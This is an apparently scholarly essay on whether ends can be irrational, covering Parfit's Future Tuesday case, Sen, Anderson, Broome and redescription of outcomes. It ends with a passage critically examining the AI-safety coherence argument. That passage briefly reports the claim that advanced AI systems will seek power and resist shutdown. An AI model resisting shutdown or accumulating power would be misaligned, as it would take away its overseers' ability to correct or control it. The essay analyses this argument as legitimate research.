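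His preferences when he makes the booking satisfy all the axioms. Suppose we score pain from 0 to 10 and set the utility of a plan to minus the total pain it brings on days other than future Tuesdays. Pain of 9 on Tuesday then has utility 0, and pain of 1 on Wednesday has utility −1. The same function handles gambles, because he can average it over their outcomes. Parfit accepts that the man has an ordering and argues that he is irrational anyway:

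1. The only thing in favour of the worse operation is that it falls on a Tuesday.
2. That a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
3. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.
4. The man's preference is therefore irrational.

Parfit accepts that unusual tastes can be rational. He says that neither loving nor hating cold showers is irrational, and that someone might sensibly choose the worse of two pains as a penance or to toughen themselves up. The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays has no such purpose when he chooses the worse pain.

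Sharon Street defended the man with Future Tuesday Indifference in 2009, as part of a wider argument that what people have reason to do depends on what they value. On this view, a perfectly coherent eccentric needn't be making any mistake. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out the two versions of the man that she distinguishes.

In Parfit's version, the man minds pain in the ordinary way once Tuesday arrives, so his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he would like to move the operation to Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay to undo the move. A Humean can criticise someone who keeps undoing his own plans, but Parfit had a different fault in mind.

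In Street's other version, the man, whom she calls Indy, doesn't mind Tuesday pain even while he is feeling it. She argues that he seems much less irrational once we imagine him in detail. He may feel the surgeon's knife as calmly as a monk walking on hot coals. If so, he barely suffers on Tuesdays, and it makes sense for him to book painful operations then.

The post replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. In a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain, so he may be responding to a difference in how the pain feels. The post removes this difference with a hypothetical machine that can produce any experience. Indy is offered a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine will make him believe that it is Wednesday, so his usual calm won't help.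 If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

The post is right that Street made Indy look sensible by making his Tuesdays less bad. But a Humean can still say, roughly as Hubin does, that someone who chooses the machine on Tuesday is very strange but not irrational. Hubin points out that a preference is arbitrary only from some point of view. Whether a pain is mine or yours is arbitrary from a moral point of view, but not when I am looking after my own interests. To show that the Tuesday man is irrational, Parfit would need a point of view that reason requires everyone to adopt, and Hubin thinks he hasn't shown that one exists. The man can't give a reason for his indifference, but nobody can give a further reason for a basic desire. If he explained that Tuesdays were special, his indifference would rest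 on that belief and wouldn't be basic.

Most people say they dislike pain because of how it feels. The Tuesday man gives the same reason for disliking it on the other six days, and he agrees that pain feels no different on a Tuesday, so he seems to be applying his own concern inconsistently. A Humean can answer that the man only ever cared about pain on the other six days. The ordering model allows such an end, so the dispute is over whether the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday could be a reason not to mind it. Parfit treats it as obvious that it could not, and Hubin wants him to prove it.

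Parfit can't base the case for irrational ends on the claim that the timing of a pain never matters. In *Rationality and Time* (Parfit 1984), he imagines waking up in hospital and not knowing which of two patients he is. One had a ten-hour operation yesterday, without anaesthetic, and has since taken a drug that made him forget it. The other will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit would much rather be the first patient, although that means ten times as much pain, and he expects most people to share this preference and see nothing irrational in it.

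He also considers people who put off a pain even though this makes it worse. The obvious objection is that coming later doesn't make a pain any less painful. He argues that defenders of self-interest can't use this objection, because a pain is no less painful when it is someone else's.

The remaining complaint is that the Tuesday man draws an arbitrary line. Parfit compares him with someone who cares only half as much about anything more than a year away. This person would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks in 11 months, because at half weight the three weeks count as one and a half. Parfit thinks this is harder to defend than caring gradually less about more distant pains, since a pain in week 53 is hardly different from one in week 52. In his view, irrationality comes in degrees, and the Tuesday man is an extreme case of a common kind of irrationality.

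### Where the ends came from

Other philosophers have looked for a way to test ends without judging which things are worth wanting. Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is irrational if it wouldn't survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which people repeatedly and vividly picture all the relevant facts. Hubin objects that a desire can fail this test without being irrational. Someone who wants tripe for dinner might lose their appetite if they kept picturing where tripe comes from, but that only shows that they are squeamish. They still have a reason to order it while they want it.

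The social theorist Jon Elster distinguished a thin theory of rationality from a broad one. *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin, 1991) explains that the thin theory requires only that a person's beliefs and desires be consistent with one another and with the person's actions. It doesn't examine what the beliefs and desires are about.

Elster's thin theory is weaker than the ordering model. He denied that continuity is part of rationality, and Mongin adds that completeness has nothing to do with consistency. Mongin also shows that an agent can have a best option without having transitive preferences. Suppose someone prefers x to y and y to z, but is indifferent between x and z. These preferences violate transitivity, yet every menu of these options contains one that is at least as good as the rest.

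Elster's broad theory also requires beliefs and desires themselves to be rational. Beliefs must rest on sound judgement of the evidence, and desires must be autonomous, which depends on how they were formed. He thought mere consistency was too weak a standard and a full theory of the true and the good too strong, and he placed the broad theory between them.

Elster's best-known example is the fox in La Fontaine's fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. The fox's preferences may be consistent before and after. Elster objects that the fox came to want the grapes less because they were out of reach, without intending to change what he wanted. This objection doesn't apply to people who deliberately train themselves to want only what they can get, as the Stoics recommended. Other cases are harder to classify. Mongin mentions a farmer who has worked in the city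 and goes back to the country out of nostalgia. He may be acting out of habit, or he may have learned something by trying both lives.

Elster thus accepts that the fox has a preference ordering but criticises how the fox acquired it. But a test of how preferences arose can't do everything Parfit wanted, because the Tuesday man might have acquired his indifference in a respectable way. Mongin thinks Elster's strategy of departing as little as possible from the thin theory produced less than he had hoped, and that he did better when he addressed the broad theory on its own terms.

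In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the American philosopher Robert Nozick kept the usual axioms and added further conditions on preferences. For example, agents should prefer that their preferences satisfy the axioms, other things being equal. They should want whatever they need to keep making choices, such as staying alive. They also shouldn't have preferences they would prefer not to have. These conditions exclude some consistent rankings, such as that of someone who wants, for no further purpose, to lose the ability to choose. They don't exclude a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays and content to be that way. Nozick admitted that nobody yet had an adequate theory of which goals are rational.

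### Acting against one's own welfare

Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, made a different complaint in *Rational Fools* (1977), where he contrasted sympathy with commitment. If the thought of other people being tortured makes you ill, and you try to stop the torture for that reason, you are acting from sympathy, and your own welfare is at stake. If the thought doesn't make you any worse off, but you try to stop the torture because you think it is wrong, you are acting from commitment.

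Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains, but when asked which apple he would have taken, he says the small one. The second boy replies that he has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. Sen observed that this reply works only if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy. If he would have taken it out of a commitment to good manners, he would have been giving something up, and he can reasonably object when the other boy takes the large one.

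Sen's argument against the standard theory runs as follows:

1. The theory gives each person a single preference ordering, which is supposed to describe their choices, reflect their interests, represent their welfare and sum up what they think they should do.
2. People who act from commitment sometimes choose an option that they expect to leave them worse off than another they could have chosen.
3. An ordering that describes such a choice ranks the two options one way, and an ordering that represents the person's welfare ranks them the other way.
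4. No single ordering can therefore do all four jobs.

Sen concluded that someone who has no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", however consistent their choices. He thought describing a person properly takes more than one ordering. He didn't deny that people have orderings or claim that any particular end is irrational.

The economist John Harsanyi had already given each person two orderings, one for ethical preferences and one for subjective preferences. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post on Sen's article, explains that Sen noticed this doesn't tell people what to do when the two orderings conflict. He proposed that people also rank whole orderings. For example, a smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining but wish she preferred abstaining. She ranks the ordering that puts abstaining first above the one she has.

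Such rankings can matter even to selfish people. Suppose two prisoners will each serve ten years if both confess and two years if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves 20 years. Prisoners who care only about their own sentences will both confess, because confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does, and each will serve ten years. If each instead acts as though he preferred to stay silent whenever the other does, and trusts the other to do the same, they will each serve two years, which is better even by their selfish orderings.

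Hausman replies by using the preference ordering only to explain choices. He defines a preference as a ranking of options that takes account of everything that matters to the agent, including moral commitments. If a customer returns the extra change a cashier gave her by mistake, she prefers returning it to keeping it, even if keeping it would make her better off. Her preferences and beliefs together explain her choice, but we need some other account of her welfare.

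This is a good defence of the ordering model. It succeeds by rejecting Sen's first premise, so it doesn't help economists who infer from people's choices what is good for them. It also leaves out how a commitment works. One person may refuse to betray a friend for £1,000 because she thinks the friendship is worth more, and another because she would never put a price on a friend. If neither is ever offered more, their choices will support the same ranking, even though only the first weighed the friendship against the money.

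### Different ways of valuing

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson goes further than Sen, arguing that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she claims that different things call for different attitudes, so that we should love our children, respect strangers, admire great paintings and merely use a hammer. She holds that these attitudes differ in kind, so respect isn't a small amount of love, and that acting rationally means acting in ways that properly express them. She concludes that no single scale can measure the worth of everything we value, and that rational choice isn't a matter of getting as much value as possible.

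Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house and then learns that her mother is seriously ill. On Anderson's view, she needn't decide whether her mother or her friend is worth more, and there may be no good reason to compare them this way. She asks what she owes each of them in this situation, and perhaps decides to visit her mother and apologise to her friend.

This argument doesn't refute the ordering model. Anderson denies that there is an ordering of goods by their worth, but it doesn't follow that people can't order their options. The model doesn't require all goods to share some common substance, because utility isn't a good. The woman did reach a decision, and it may reflect a definite preference for visiting her mother over helping with the move.

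Her theory creates more difficulty when it matters how someone brings an outcome about. Suppose a woman owns her late father's watch. She would rather give it to her nephew than keep it, but she would rather keep it than sell it to him for £300, because selling it would treat a keepsake as merchandise. If a thief had taken the watch, however, she would rather have £300 from her insurer than nothing. If we describe the outcomes only by who has the watch and the money, and ignore the difference between a nephew and a thief, her preferences form a cycle:

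- no watch and no money is better than the watch;
- the watch is better than no watch and £300;
- no watch and £300 is better than no watch and no money.

On Anderson's account, she has done nothing wrong. Giving the watch away expresses affection, selling it doesn't, and claiming on the insurance expresses nothing about her father. The cycle disappears if we treat "sold to my nephew" and "stolen, with compensation" as different outcomes. A defender of the model therefore has to include the meaning of an act in the description of its outcome, and can do so only if there is some limit on when two outcomes count as different.

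### The rule about means

All the Humean replies so far assume that it is at least irrational not to take the means to one's ends. Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard, two American philosophers writing in the 1990s, argued that this assumption already goes beyond what desires can supply. Hampton's version of the argument can be put like this:

1. According to the Humean, people who have an end, and know what they must do to achieve it, ought to do it or give up the end.
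2. This rule applies to people whether or not they want to follow it.
3. The authority of the rule therefore doesn't come from a desire.
4. So at least one norm of reason has authority that no desire gives it.
5. Humeans therefore can't reject norms about ends merely because no desire supports those norms.

This argument removes one reason for thinking that no end could be irrational, but it doesn't establish that any end is. Minner (2020), in *Rationality, Normativity, and Emotions*, makes a related point against Weber's distinction between instrumentally rational and value-rational action. Minner argues that calling an action irrational means saying that it violates some standard, so even the choice of efficient means depends on norms.

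Korsgaard drew a stronger conclusion. In one of her examples, Howard is in his thirties and needs a course of injections now if he is to live past 50. He refuses because injections horrify him. If Howard's end is simply whatever he most wants at the moment, then his end is to avoid the injections, and refusing is an excellent means to it. She argued that if ends are understood this way, nobody could ever break the rule that we should take the means to our ends, and a rule that nobody can break doesn't guide anyone. To say that Howard is making a mistake, we have to say that living past 50 is his end even while he most wants to avoid the injections. Korsgaard thought this requires a norm that gives him reason to pursue some ends even when he wants something else more.

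Hubin's gambler suggests a reply to Korsgaard's argument. She wants only to win and knows the odds, but she still bets badly, so she breaks the rule without violating any norm about what to want. This reply works only if desires are more than a summary of what people choose. Hubin notes that people who define beliefs and desires by behaviour often deny that such cases are possible. Korsgaard's argument therefore works best against revealed preference theory, under which the gambler's bet would be evidence that she didn't only want to win.

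Jamie Dreier, another defender of the Humean view, accepted in 1997 that the rule about means can't depend on a desire. Suppose a woman wants to get fit and knows that she must exercise, but isn't moved to exercise. Giving her a further desire, to take the means to her ends, wouldn't help. She would have to take the means to satisfy that desire too, which is what she doesn't do, and the same would be true of any other desire we added.

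Dreier concluded that the means-end rule is special because someone who doesn't follow it can't act for reasons at all. Someone who doesn't care about morality, or about pain on future Tuesdays, can still act for plenty of reasons. So Humeans can accept one norm that doesn't depend on desire and still ask for an argument before they accept any others. This seems a fair reply to Hampton. Humeans must concede that not every norm depends on desire, but her argument offers no positive case for a norm about ends.

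Hubin gave a different reply in 2001, arguing that the Humean only assesses actions from the agent's own point of view and makes no claim about what anyone ought to do unconditionally. Similarly, a chess coach can call a move bad without thinking that anyone ought to win at chess. This reply avoids Hampton's argument but weakens the charge of irrationality, since people who don't care how well they serve their own ends can dismiss it.

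Neither reply by itself protects the ordering axioms. Hampton argued separately that the axioms of expected utility govern how an agent's ends must fit together, so anyone who treats them as requirements of reason has already gone beyond advice about means. Humeans can answer with the money pumps, but these make a stronger case against cycles than against violations of continuity or completeness. Dreier claims that agents can't act for reasons without the rule about means, but they can do so without completeness. The would-be poet who can't rank poetry against law can still sign up for a writing course once she has chosen poetry.

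## Whether any choice can be made consistent by redescribing the options

Whether the woman with her late father's watch has cyclic preferences depends on how finely we describe her options. If we may always add detail, nobody ever violates the ordering axioms, so testing for violations requires someone to decide which details count.

### The polite guest

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, imagines a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the fruit basket or have nothing. She would like the apple but has nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Her choice from the smaller menu requires u(nothing) > u(apple), and her choice from the larger one requires u(apple) ≥ u(nothing), so no utility function fits both. Economists call it menu-dependence when the ranking of two options changes with what else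 is on offer.

Menu-dependence can also arise because people learn something from a menu. In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay away if the acquaintance offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. She likes tea as much as before, but she has learned something about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine.

Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the aims, values or norms behind them. An observer who had never heard of table manners would call the guest inconsistent. This is a serious objection to revealed preference theory, because its weak axiom was meant to test consistency from choices alone.

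### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, describes a man whose preferences form a much longer cycle. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers the higher one. But the highest settings are agony. White (2017) explains that a man who reached 1,000 would gladly return all $10 million to have the device switched off.

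Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, considers it misleading to say that the puzzle is how a series of rational steps can leave the man worse off than when he started. His preferences form a circle, so wherever he stops, he prefers some other setting and the same complaint applies. In *Choosing Well* (2023), she argues that people also sort options into categories, such as "great" and "terrible". On her view, the man's cyclic preferences are rationally permissible, but it is irrational for him to finish in a terrible category when a great one was available. He should stop at one of the great settings, even though he would prefer the next one.

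Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, replies that the man can avoid disaster without categories. She considers a rule from the theory of tournaments, where one option beats another if it is preferred to it. The rule excludes an option if some alternative beats both it and everything it beats. A setting with mild pain and a fair amount of money should exclude setting 1,000. In the dean's scheme, the free professorship excludes the same professorship minus $20. Like Andreou's rule, Thoma's has to apply to the whole series of choices, and both sometimes require people to choose against their preferences.

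Defenders of the ordering model can instead deny that it is rational to prefer each setting to the one before it. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares the case to pollution, where regulators look for the level at which the harm from a little more pollution begins to exceed the benefit. Suppose the man counts the pain added by each step as a loss of 600 points. The first payment is worth 1,000 points to him, the second 999, and so on down to 1 for the last. He gains from each of the first 400 steps, breaks even on the next, and loses on the rest. At setting 1,000 he is 99,500 points worse off than at zero.

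This answer doesn't require him to feel each loss. Some steps must make his pain worse even if he doesn't notice, since otherwise a thousand steps wouldn't make it worse either. In practice he would struggle to find the best setting, because he can't know in advance what years of pain and wealth would be like. Budolfson also raises a harder case, in which the man knows he is at the best setting and can take only one more step. If accepting $10,000 for an unnoticeable increase in pain seems rational, that is probably because we imagine what the money would mean to someone who hadn't already collected $4 million. The self-torturer is more plausibly making a mistake than showing that cyclic preferences can be rational.

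### Adding detail to the outcomes

The guest doesn't seem to be making any mistake, so defenders of the model redescribe her options. "Taking an apple and leaving one" and "taking the last apple" become different outcomes. If these have utilities of 2 and 0, and having nothing has a utility of 1, she maximises a single utility function by taking an apple when there are two and taking nothing when there is only one.

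Ordinary uncertainty is enough to explain why the visitor declines tea. Suppose tea with a respectable host is worth 10 to her, tea with a cocaine user −10, and staying at home 0. If she initially thinks there is a 10% chance that her host uses cocaine, going is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Once she hears the second offer, she is sure of it, and going is worth −10. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, credit the economist Walter Bossert with a general theory along these lines.

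They are less impressed by attempts to treat the Allais choices the same way. Lotteries 2 and 4 both have a 1% chance of paying nothing in the event where the alternative pays $1 million. The usual suggestion is that someone who chose lottery 2 and won nothing would bitterly regret giving up a certain $1 million, so the outcome is really "$0 with regret". But theories of regret normally compare what people get with what the rejected lottery would have paid in the same event. That is $1 million in both cases, so the regret is the same and can't explain why people switch.

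Disappointment explains the Allais choices better. It depends on how a prize compares with the lottery's average payout, which is $1.39 million for lottery 2 and $0.5 million for lottery 4, so winning nothing is more disappointing in lottery 2. However, counting disappointment makes the value of a prize in one event depend on the prizes in other events, which the independence axiom was supposed to rule out. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that neither feeling can both explain the Allais choices and preserve the axiom.

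Wolfgang Schwarz suggests keeping the expected-utility rule and constraining the utility function instead. For example, suppose that each dollar won adds 1 to utility, and each dollar by which a prize falls short of the lottery's average subtracts 1.1. In millions, lottery 1 then has an expected utility of 1 and lottery 2 about 0.993, while lottery 3 has about 0.002 and lottery 4 has 0.005. This function yields both Allais choices, and because it specifies how much disappointment lowers utility, its predictions about other lotteries could be wrong.

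### Dated fruit and scored histories

Without constraints of this kind, redescribing the options can make any choices consistent. Suppose an agent pays a penny on the first day to swap an apple for a banana, a penny on the second to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny on the third to swap the carrot for an apple. This looks like a money pump.

Suppose fruit on different days counts as different goods. Let a banana on day 1, a carrot on day 2 and an apple on day 3 each have a utility of 1, any other fruit on those days a utility of 0, and each penny a utility of 0.01.

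| Day | If the agent trades | Utility | If it keeps the apple | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | banana, minus a penny | 0.99 | apple | 0 |
| 2 | carrot, minus a penny | 0.99 | apple | 0 |
| 3 | apple, minus a penny | 0.99 | apple | 1 |
| Total | | 2.97 | | 1 |

No other plan does better than trading every day, since the agent can get the fruit it wants on all three days only by making all three swaps, and it is happy to pay for them.

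This function fits one run of trades. An agent that would pay to move round the circle from any fruit, on any day, needs a different function, such as one that gives a point for each day it holds the fruit that follows yesterday's in the circle. That isn't an absurd thing to want, and most of us would think a person who paid a penny a day for a change of fruit was sensible.

The same trick works for any fixed policy. For example, a machine might always take the left-hand of two boxes, whatever they contain. If it chooses once a day for two days, the possible sequences are left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. The machine maximises utility if we give left-left a utility of 1 and the others 0. For a more complicated policy, we can list every possible history of what happens to the agent and what it does, and assign 1 to those in which the agent follows its policy throughout and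 0 to the rest. Following the policy then guarantees the maximum utility of 1, however chance events turn out.

Ranking lotteries over histories by their average score satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. We could construct such a scoring function for the self-torturer, the dean's candidate or a falling stone. A constant function would fit too, but every policy maximises it, whereas this function gives 0 to any history in which the agent departs from its policy.

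Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa, who complained in 1968 that with this sort of flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero". They also quote Amos Tversky, who wrote in 1975 that without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, the theory becomes empty as both a description and a norm.

### Maurice's holidays

John Broome used this problem to attack the Humean view of ends. Mamou (2018) sets out Broome's example in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to going mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he would feel like a coward if he turned down mountaineering to stay in.

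Maurice can say that his preferences aren't cyclic, because staying at home when he could have gone to Rome isn't the same as staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Assigning these two outcomes utilities of 4 and 1, Rome 3 and mountaineering 2 matches his preferences for home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home.

If Maurice may redescribe his options this way, so may anyone else. Three destinations make three pairs. If there are no ties, there are eight possible patterns of preference within those pairs, of which six are transitive and two are cycles. Once the description of each destination includes the alternative rejected for it, no outcome appears in more than one pair. All eight patterns are then consistent, because nobody could offer Maurice a choice between "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering".

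Broome's argument against the Humean then runs as follows:

1. A moderate Humean believes that any preference is rational as long as it is consistent with the person's other preferences.
2. If people may distinguish outcomes however they like, every pattern of preferences among the options they can actually choose between is consistent.
3. Transitivity therefore excludes something only if rationality limits these distinctions. It could forbid us to count two outcomes as different unless it is rational to prefer one to the other. Or it could let us count them as different but require indifference between them.
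4. Either limit implies that some preferences are irrational whatever else the person prefers.
5. A moderate Humean can't accept this, and so must either allow every pattern of preferences or stop being a Humean.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that a Humean cannot be moderate. To count Maurice's preferences as cyclic, we would have to say it is irrational for him to care whether he looks like a coward.

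### What Maurice actually cares about

Jamie Dreier, who defended the Humean view of means and ends, thinks Broome has overlooked a simpler limit on redescription. We can ask Maurice whether he cares about turning down the mountains. If he does, his preferences are consistent. If he never noticed the circle, or noticed it but doesn't care how staying at home compares with what he turned down, his preferences are irrational. On his view, the right description depends on whether Maurice does care, regardless of whether he ought to.

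Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer staying at home to mountaineering if he could somehow do so without having turned down the mountains. Mamou objects that the same circle of preferences can have other explanations, which this test misses. Mauricette has Maurice's three preferences, but hers form a circle because she feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She would prefer mountaineering to home even if staying didn't mean turning down the mountains, so she fails the test, although her preferences seem just as reasonable. Dreier could test every such comparison, but Mamou thinks it implausible that people must settle so many imaginary choices to count as rational.

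Mamou's own defence is that decision theory starts from a description that is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't say both that the three destinations are a complete description and that his feelings about cowardice matter. Once he settles on a description, transitivity applies to it as usual. Mamou wants a separate theory to determine which description is right, and admits that the dispute about Humeanism could start again within that theory.

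The Humean can answer Broome with Dreier's idea, even if Dreier's test needs work. Any limit on distinctions could come from what the person in fact cares about, whereas step 3 assumes that it must come from what it is rational to prefer. Baccelli and Mongin also think that using the agent's actual preferences is the best principle on offer, though they note that it can be hard to apply. For example, the polite guest can tell us why she left the apple, but someone who has made the Allais choices may not know whether one way of winning nothing is a different outcome from another.

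Someone who defines preferences by choices can't use this answer. The guest's two choices could reflect good manners, a mistake or a taste for eating only when the basket is full, and only further evidence can show which.

### Ways to give the axioms content

A modeller who can't or doesn't want to ask agents what they care about could instead allow only differences between options that the modeller can observe. This rule would exclude some of the most reasonable distinctions, such as those based on regret or feelings of cowardice. But it would still allow options to be distinguished by menu or by date, as in the fruit example.

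Consistency can rule out some choices if the relevant features of the options are listed in advance. If an economist decides to describe fruit by type and quantity only, the three swaps show that the agent has no ordering over fruit so described. The economist can choose this list for convenience, without taking a view on what is worth wanting. The finding is definite, but it doesn't show that the agent has no ordering at all, since the agent may care about something the economist left out. Nor does the list itself establish what a rational agent should care about. Anyone who used it to call the guest irrational would be assuming that manners don't matter.

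A preference for simple utility functions excludes the scored histories more effectively. Ten choices between two boxes have 1,024 possible sequences, and the easiest way to specify which of them gets a 1 is to state the machine's policy, so the utility function adds nothing to a description of what the machine does. "Prefers more money to less", by contrast, summarises many choices. But a utility function that gives a point for each change of fruit is also simple, and so is one that ignores pain on future Tuesdays, so a preference for simplicity would not exclude either. Simplicity also depends partly on the language used, because some dated preferences would be short to state if a single word meant "a banana on Monday or a carrot on Tuesday".

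Choosing a simple model doesn't involve judging ends, and it makes sense for description and prediction, because a model with too many adjustable parts will fit noise in the data. But simplicity doesn't work as a norm of rationality, because having complicated tastes doesn't make someone irrational.

The most informative test is whether a function fitted to past choices predicts new ones. After three days of swaps, the function that rewards a change of fruit implies that the agent will pay for a banana on day 4. If the dated function gives all fruit a utility of 0 from day 4 onwards, it implies that the agent will keep its apple and save the penny. If we extend the dated function so that it repeats every three days, both functions imply a swap on day 4, but we can start the agent with a carrot on day 1 of the next round and see whether it still pays for an apple. The politeness explanation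 also predicts that the guest will leave the last biscuit, take one of two pears, and eat the last apple when she is alone at home.

We can predict an agent's choices without judging its ends. Successful predictions are also evidence for a description of the options, but not conclusive evidence, since different motives may lead to the same choices in every case we have tried. We can't predict anything from the claim that an agent, human or artificial, will maximise utility until we specify what the utility depends on.

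Being able to predict an agent's choices doesn't give us a norm for judging them either. The dean can make money from the candidate because her choices are entirely predictable. To criticise her, we have to assume that a professorship after three swaps is the same to her as the professorship she started with. If she says it is, the criticism rests on what she cares about, so a Humean can make it. Thoma argues that preferences between whole options are only fallible summaries of more basic attitudes, such as wanting more money or less pain, and that rational choice should serve those attitudes. On this view, the fruit trader is making a mistake if it cares only about taste and money.

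An agent that really wants bananas on day 1 and carrots on day 2 is making no mistake by its own standards. Anyone who calls it irrational has to argue that the date is no reason to want a banana, just as Parfit argued that pain falling on a Tuesday is no reason to disregard it.

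## Whether capable AI systems will come to act as expected-utility maximisers

To predict how a powerful AI system will behave, we need to know which preferences it is likely to have, not whether unusual preferences are irrational. One partial answer is the coherence argument, which has circulated in AI safety since the late 2000s. According to this argument, a capable system will act as an expected-utility maximiser whatever it wants, because agents that act in any other way waste things they value.

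### An argument from waste

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley traces the argument to a 2007 paper by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who claimed to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from an absence of "vulnerabilities" instead of from axioms. In 2008 Omohundro described vulnerabilities as flaws that make a system lose resources without benefit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in several essays, including Arbital's introduction to expected utility. Thornley reconstructs the argument like this:

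1. Unless an agent's choices fit expected-utility maximisation, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will therefore act as expected-utility maximisers.

People who make this argument often add that such systems will seek power and resources, and will resist attempts to shut them down.

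Advanced systems can be expected to avoid waste because of how people build them. Developers work to make each system more capable, companies keep the systems that perform well and drop the rest, and AI systems increasingly help to train their successors. If an inconsistency makes a system less capable, these practices should tend to remove it.

Arbital uses the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget, to show how avoiding waste can produce consistent valuations. Suppose he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down ten dialysis machines that cost $100,000 each and would save three people each. He could have saved 30 people for the same money. If he makes every such improvement, then there is some price per life, perhaps $500,000, such that he took every option that cost less per life, except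 any too large for his remaining budget, and refused every option that cost more. He may never have thought of a price, and may find the idea offensive.

Robert's goal already ranks every outcome by the number of lives saved. But a similar argument works if he cares about children and pensioners separately and has no settled view of how to compare them. Suppose that in January he refuses a change that would save five more pensioners and one fewer child. In June he refuses a change that would save three more children and three fewer pensioners. If he had accepted both, he would have saved two more children and two more pensioners. To avoid this kind of waste, he has to trade one group against the other at a consistent rate all year.

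Training could have the same effect on an AI system. If developers score a system on its total results over thousands of tasks, and it trades speed against accuracy at different rates on different tasks, it will be slower and less accurate overall than it could have been. This is a good reason to expect some consistency, but only in trade-offs that the system faces often, and only if a gain on one task can make up for a loss on another.

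### What the theorems prove

Thornley's main objection is that no theorem supports the first step of the argument. He goes through the results that people usually cite for it:

| Theorem | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences among lotteries fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms | The four axioms; the probabilities are given |
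| Savage | Preferences among acts determine both the agent's probabilities and its utilities | A different set of axioms, including completeness |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | A similar result for preferences about which propositions are true | Its own axioms, again including completeness |
| Dutch books | An agent will accept bets that lose overall if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability, or if it revises them by a non-standard rule | The agent bets in line with its beliefs |
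| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Those conditions |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | Complete and transitive preferences |

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey concern preferences, not losses. The Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. Cox's theorem is also only about beliefs. An agent could have flawless probabilities and still prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea.

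The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to what the argument needs. Suppose a delivery robot must choose a route without knowing whether there is ice on the roads. The numbers are utilities:

| Route | Ice | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 4 | 0 |
| Bridge | 0 | 4 |
| Hill | 1 | 1 |

Neither the tunnel nor the bridge is better than the hill in both kinds of weather, but if the robot tosses a coin between them, it gets an average of 2 in either, so the hill is dominated. The hill is also not the best choice at any probability of ice, because either the tunnel or the bridge always has an expected utility of at least 2. If the hill were worth 3 in both kinds of weather, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice when the probability of ice is one half. The theorem establishes that the two tests, whether an option is undominated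 and whether it is the best choice at some probability, always agree.

We could fill in the table only because each outcome already had a utility. If the prizes were the collector's Fabergé egg and wedding album, which she can't rank, no single number for each prize would represent her preferences. Thornley explained in reply to Yudkowsky that the proof then fails, because it needs a number for each outcome to represent policies as points in space. Each point is a list of a policy's utilities, one for each state of the world. The proof finds a flat surface that separates the chosen policy from everything that would dominate it, and gets the probabilities from the slope of that surface.

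Omohundro's own derivation has the same gap. According to Thornley, he overlooked completeness and so took the absence of cycles to be enough for an ordering. He also overlooked continuity. He described part of his argument as a simpler version of a 1987 paper by Green, but Green had assumed every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence.

### How much the missing theorem matters

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* that every theorem has conditions and that a plain-English summary needn't list them all. He offered a small coherence theorem of his own, about a machine that has a price for moving between any two possible worlds. The price is negative when the machine would need compensation. Suppose it would pay £3 to move from the first world to the second, and £2 to move from the second to the third. If no round trip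 can lose it money overall, it must demand at least £5 to move from the third world back to the first.

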